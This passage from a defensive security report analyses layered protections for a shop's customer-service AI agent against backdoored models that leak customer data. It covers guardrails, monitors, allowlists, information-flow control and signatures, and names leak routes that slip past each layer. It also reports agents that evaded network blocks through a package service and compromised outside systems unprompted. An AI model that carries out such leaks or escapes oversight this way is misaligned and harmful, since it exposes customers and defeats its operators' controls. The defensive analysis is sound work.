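Two content guardrails are likely to miss the same leaks, because both check for harmful or manipulative text and a leak in the shop is a well-formed call containing ordinary customer data. On directly poisoned website data, Boisvert and colleagues measured detection rates of 3.19% for AprielGuard and 7.46% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. They don't report how often the two flagged the same sample, so the combined rate could be anywhere from 7.46% (complete overlap) to 10.65% (no overlap). Even with no overlap, the pair would miss about 89% of the poisoned samples, so combining them would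 not help much.

The developer also has to decide what happens when two checks disagree. Suppose the two filters with 20% miss rates each flag 5% of harmless calls, and all their errors are independent.

| Rule | Leaks missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter objects | 4% | 9.75% |
| Block only if both object | 36% | 0.25% |

The first rule suits filters that rarely raise false alarms. When attacks are very rare, false alarms can make it unusable.

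### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models and one has a backdoor. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models. Zeng and colleagues' classifier for directly edited models had a detection rate of 91.4% and a false positive rate of 9.7%. It would probably flag the backdoored model but also about 97 of the 999 clean ones, so a flagged model would have less than a 1% chance of being backdoored.

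Since the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%, the company could face between 20 and 260 false alarms.

The same problem affects a monitor that checks tool calls. If one call in 10,000 is malicious, the 1.73% false positive rate that Pallakonda and colleagues measured would produce about 173 false alarms for each real leak, even if the monitor caught every leak.

A second check can reduce these numbers sharply. Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged item is malicious:

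```
odds after the check = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)
```

A flag from the monitor multiplies the odds that a call is a leak by about 58 (100% / 1.73%), from 1 to 9,999 to 1 to 173. A second check could examine only the flagged calls. If it detects 90% of leaks, wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls and makes errors independently of the monitor, it would reduce the false alarms from 173 to about 9 but miss one leak in ten. A second audit with the same rates would reduce the number of clean models flagged from 97 to about 5, but it would also lower the chance of catching the bad one from 91% to 82%.

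Results from the *SilentCall* monitor can be used to test whether its classifier and judge models make independent errors. The classifier wrongly flagged 16.35% of harmless calls, and Pallakonda and colleagues also ran each judge model without it. Multiplying the classifier's false positive rate by a judge's gives the combined rate to expect if their errors were independent.

| Judge | False positives, judge alone | Expected with the classifier, if independent | Measured with the classifier |
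|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 7.4% | 1.21% | 1.73% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 6.4% | 1.05% | 0.73% |
| GPT-5 nano | 4.3% | 0.70% | 0.67% |

The 2B judge produced about 40% more false alarms than expected if its errors were independent of the classifier's, which fits the earlier sign that it partly repeated the classifier's assessment of danger. GPT-5 nano came close to the expected number, and the smallest judge produced fewer false alarms than expected. The classifier missed no leaks in this test, so the results don't show whether the checks would miss the same ones.

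A check that uses other information is more likely to make different errors. Many of the classifier's false alarms were for read-only commands or file deletions, which don't send data anywhere. Software could compare the destination of each flagged call with a list of approved addresses and send a person only the calls to unlisted addresses. That would probably remove most of the 173 false alarms and keep every flagged leak to an unlisted server, but it would also discard correct warnings about leaks through approved services.

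A person is a poor choice for the second check if most alarms are false. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users may review each call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps giving correct results.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Like NIST, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted and having software outside it check every action against a fixed policy. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents, all of which involved a failure to control where information could go. These attacks came from outside content such as web pages, but a limit on the agent's actions also applies to a call that a backdoor produces.

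The shop can start by restricting the agent's tools. In Boisvert and colleagues' example of a poisoned conversation, the agent leaks data through a general tool that can send it to any web address. Processing a return doesn't require such a tool. If the agent sometimes has to book a courier, the shop can give it a tool that accepts only an order number. Ordinary software can then fill in the address and contact the courier, so the model can't choose another recipient.

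Other tools can also send data out. The agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* leaked data through what looked like searches, so a search tool needs a list of permitted destinations too.

A network rule can enforce such a list even if someone overlooks a tool, but it has to cover every route. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, October 2026), a study from the software company JFrog, found that blocking web traffic did not stop a leak through name resolution, the system that looks up network addresses. A resolver that answered only for approved names did stop it.

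An approved service can also let an agent get around network restrictions if it forwards requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how OpenAI's agents did this during internal evaluations in 2026. The rules blocked their direct connections, but a shared service for downloading software packages could make outside requests for them. The agents went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, without any attacker directing them.

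Credentials are easier to protect than customer records because the agent rarely needs to read them. A separate service can hold the passwords and make authenticated requests for the agent, which would leave the *SilentCall* backdoor with nothing useful to upload. The shop's agent does need customer records, but the database could release only the record of the customer who has logged in, so a leak would expose one customer per conversation. Ordinary software has to handle the login, because a backdoored agent that checks identities itself could open any record.

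The shop can also require a person to approve any transfer to a new recipient. The approval screen should show the destination and data from the call itself, because the agent's description may omit the leak. Limiting approvals to these transfers keeps the requests few enough to read.

### Tracking where data may go

A list of destinations applies equally to all data, so it can't let the courier receive an address but not a card number. Information-flow control can, because it attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a design called FIDES that uses two labels. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it.

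When the model combines two pieces of data, the software assumes that the result may contain both. Only people allowed to read both may read the result:

```
readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
send only if recipients ⊆ readers(data)
```

Suppose only the shop and the customer may read her payment details, while the courier may also read her address. If the model reads both and then writes a message to the courier, the software blocks it, even if the message contains only the address. FIDES can avoid this by storing the address in a variable. The model passes on the variable's name without reading the contents, so the address keeps its own label and the courier may still read it.

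FIDES and a related design, CaMeL, also divide the work between two models. A planner chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. In CaMeL, the planner chooses the whole sequence of calls in advance, and in FIDES it chooses one call at a time. Both designs are meant to prevent injected instructions from influencing which tools the agent uses.

### What the protection costs

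With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks switched off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

The loss in completed tasks is larger when these designs are compared with an unprotected agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put it at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They argue that this comparison is unfair because it assumes a person approves every action the unprotected agent takes but none of the actions that the protected agent's policy blocks.

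When no approvals were available, an ordinary agent that runs on OpenAI's o3-mini and needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks. With the same model, FIDES completed 50.1%, and a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies completed 59.1%. When approvals were available, the ordinary agent needed about 48 in total across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19.

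The number of approvals an agent needs and the number of tasks it completes also depend on the type of work. On a set of simple web tasks, such as posting a comment, the version that knows the policies needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The planner could do these tasks without reading any untrusted text. A customer service agent often has to read a record or message before it can decide what to do, so the shop's agent will probably need more approvals or complete fewer tasks.

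Labels also tend to spread until they restrict almost everything. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using groups of agents that share tasks of up to 20 tool calls. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When a task had four sensitive calls, sending all messages through a central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it.

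The simulation used no language model and didn't measure completed tasks. But the shop's agent reads a customer record near the start of most conversations, so nearly everything it writes afterwards would carry that record's label. The shop would have to define exceptions, and each exception is another possible way for data to leak.

### If the planner is backdoored

The guarantees of FIDES and CaMeL assume that the planner is trustworthy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that in such designs the planner alone determines which calls run and in what order. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner therefore doesn't help if the planner's own weights contain an instruction to leak data.

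Keeping untrusted data from the planner might still hide the trigger. If the software labels a customer record as untrusted, the planner never reads the line of administrative text that activates the backdoor. But the shop may well label its own database as trusted, and a trigger date in the system message reaches the planner either way.

CaMeL's policy checks run outside the model, so they can block some unsafe calls even if the model's plan is corrupted, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes. How many they block depends on the exact rule.

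The rule that every recipient must be an allowed reader applies regardless of why the planner chose a call, so it should stop a backdoored planner from sending a customer's record to an attacker if the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues point out that the rule covers only data sent directly. An observer might still infer a little from which permitted calls the agent makes.

The policy that Kolluri and colleagues tested allows a call that sends data if the recipients are permitted to read that data. It makes an exception if the planner decided on the call after reading only trusted text, which lets users share data with someone new. The exception would also let through a leak triggered by a date, because the planner may have read only the system message and the user's request, which both count as trusted text. An organisation that suspects its model has a backdoor would have to drop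 the exception or require a person to approve each use of it.

This follows from the written rules. Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. assume a trusted planner, so their experiments don't show how well the policies would contain a backdoored planner.

### What a signature shows

A digital signature lets a buyer check that a model came from a particular supplier and hasn't been changed since, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about signed documentation and code. In the *SilentCall* attack, the publisher is the attacker, so the signature would be valid. After environment poisoning, an honest developer could unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

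Signatures do help against tampering by others. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that people quickly repackage released models in compressed formats, which many users run, and that whoever makes a copy could add a backdoor. The original developer's signature would not match such a copy. A signature can also confirm that the running model is the one that passed the audit, which matters because an employee with access to the weights could change them afterwards.

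In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues published recommendations for sites that host models and for vendors:

- Audit every model's weights with leading AI agents, and compare the model with the base model its publisher declares.
- Test agent platforms against backdoored models as well as prompt injections.
- Show a model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it, and warn that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety.

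They advise companies and users to prefer official, traceable releases and to ask vendors what they changed and how they audited the result. A model's popularity is not evidence that it is safe. Users should also limit the agent's permissions, keep logs of its commands, file changes and network calls, and require approval before it runs commands, changes files or sends data out.

Comparing a model with its base model works best against Zeng and colleagues' attack, which changes a few neurons by a large amount. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning is harder to detect because fine-tuning changes many weights.

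### The shop's agent behind several layers

Suppose the shop downloads a model, fine-tunes it on purchased conversations and uses all of these defences. The table lists them in the order they apply.

| Layer | Evidence | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model from a known supplier | Reveals altered files by design | A backdoor that the supplier trained in, knowingly or not |
| Guardrail models that filter the conversations | Detected at most 7.8% of directly poisoned shop data in tests by Boisvert and colleagues | Most conversations that contain a leak but no injected instruction |
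| Clean fine-tuning | Cut one leak from 100% to 7–20%, but left another above 90% | A stronger backdoor, which the shop can't measure |
| Audit of the finished model | A classifier by Zeng and colleagues flagged 32 of 35 edited models | A kind of backdoor that the audit wasn't built for |
| Narrow tools and listed destinations | An allowlisting resolver stopped the leak built by Haryati and Zychlinski | A leak through an approved tool or service |
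| Rule on who may read the data | Policies in FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, with a trusted planner | A leak that fits an exception |
| Tool-call monitor | Caught all 3,181 copies of one leak in tests by Pallakonda and colleagues | A call that appears to fit the request |
| Human approval | Testers in Anthropic's study rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands | Anything that an inattentive reviewer accepts |

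Multiplying the miss rates in this table would give a meaningless result because the tests used different agents and attacks. The monitor's miss rate of zero on one leak would also make the whole product zero.

Tracing individual attacks that get past some of the defences is more useful. Suppose the backdoor has survived the first four layers. A customer asks to return a water bottle, and the agent opens her record, which contains the trigger.

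If the agent tries to send the record to an unknown server, the shop's limits stop it, because the agent has no general tool for sending data and the network refuses unlisted addresses. A refused connection would also give the shop a good reason to take the model offline and investigate, since an agent with a few narrow tools should almost never try to reach an unlisted address.

The agent might instead email the record to an outsider through the shop's own mail system. The network allows this because the mail server is on the list. The rule on readers blocks the message if the software checks the recipient's address as well as the server. The monitor might also flag the email, since a return request doesn't require it, but Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor only on a credential upload. The simplest protection is a mail tool that can send only to the address on the customer's account.

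The hardest leak to stop is one that closely resembles what the customer wants. Suppose she asks the shop's agent to send her receipt to her accountant, and it sends the receipt to the attacker's address instead. The shop has made an exception for new recipients, the mail server is approved, and the call fits her request except for the address, which the monitor might not check. Software could compare the recipient with the address she typed, or show her the actual address and ask her to confirm it, though confirmation fails if she approves without reading.
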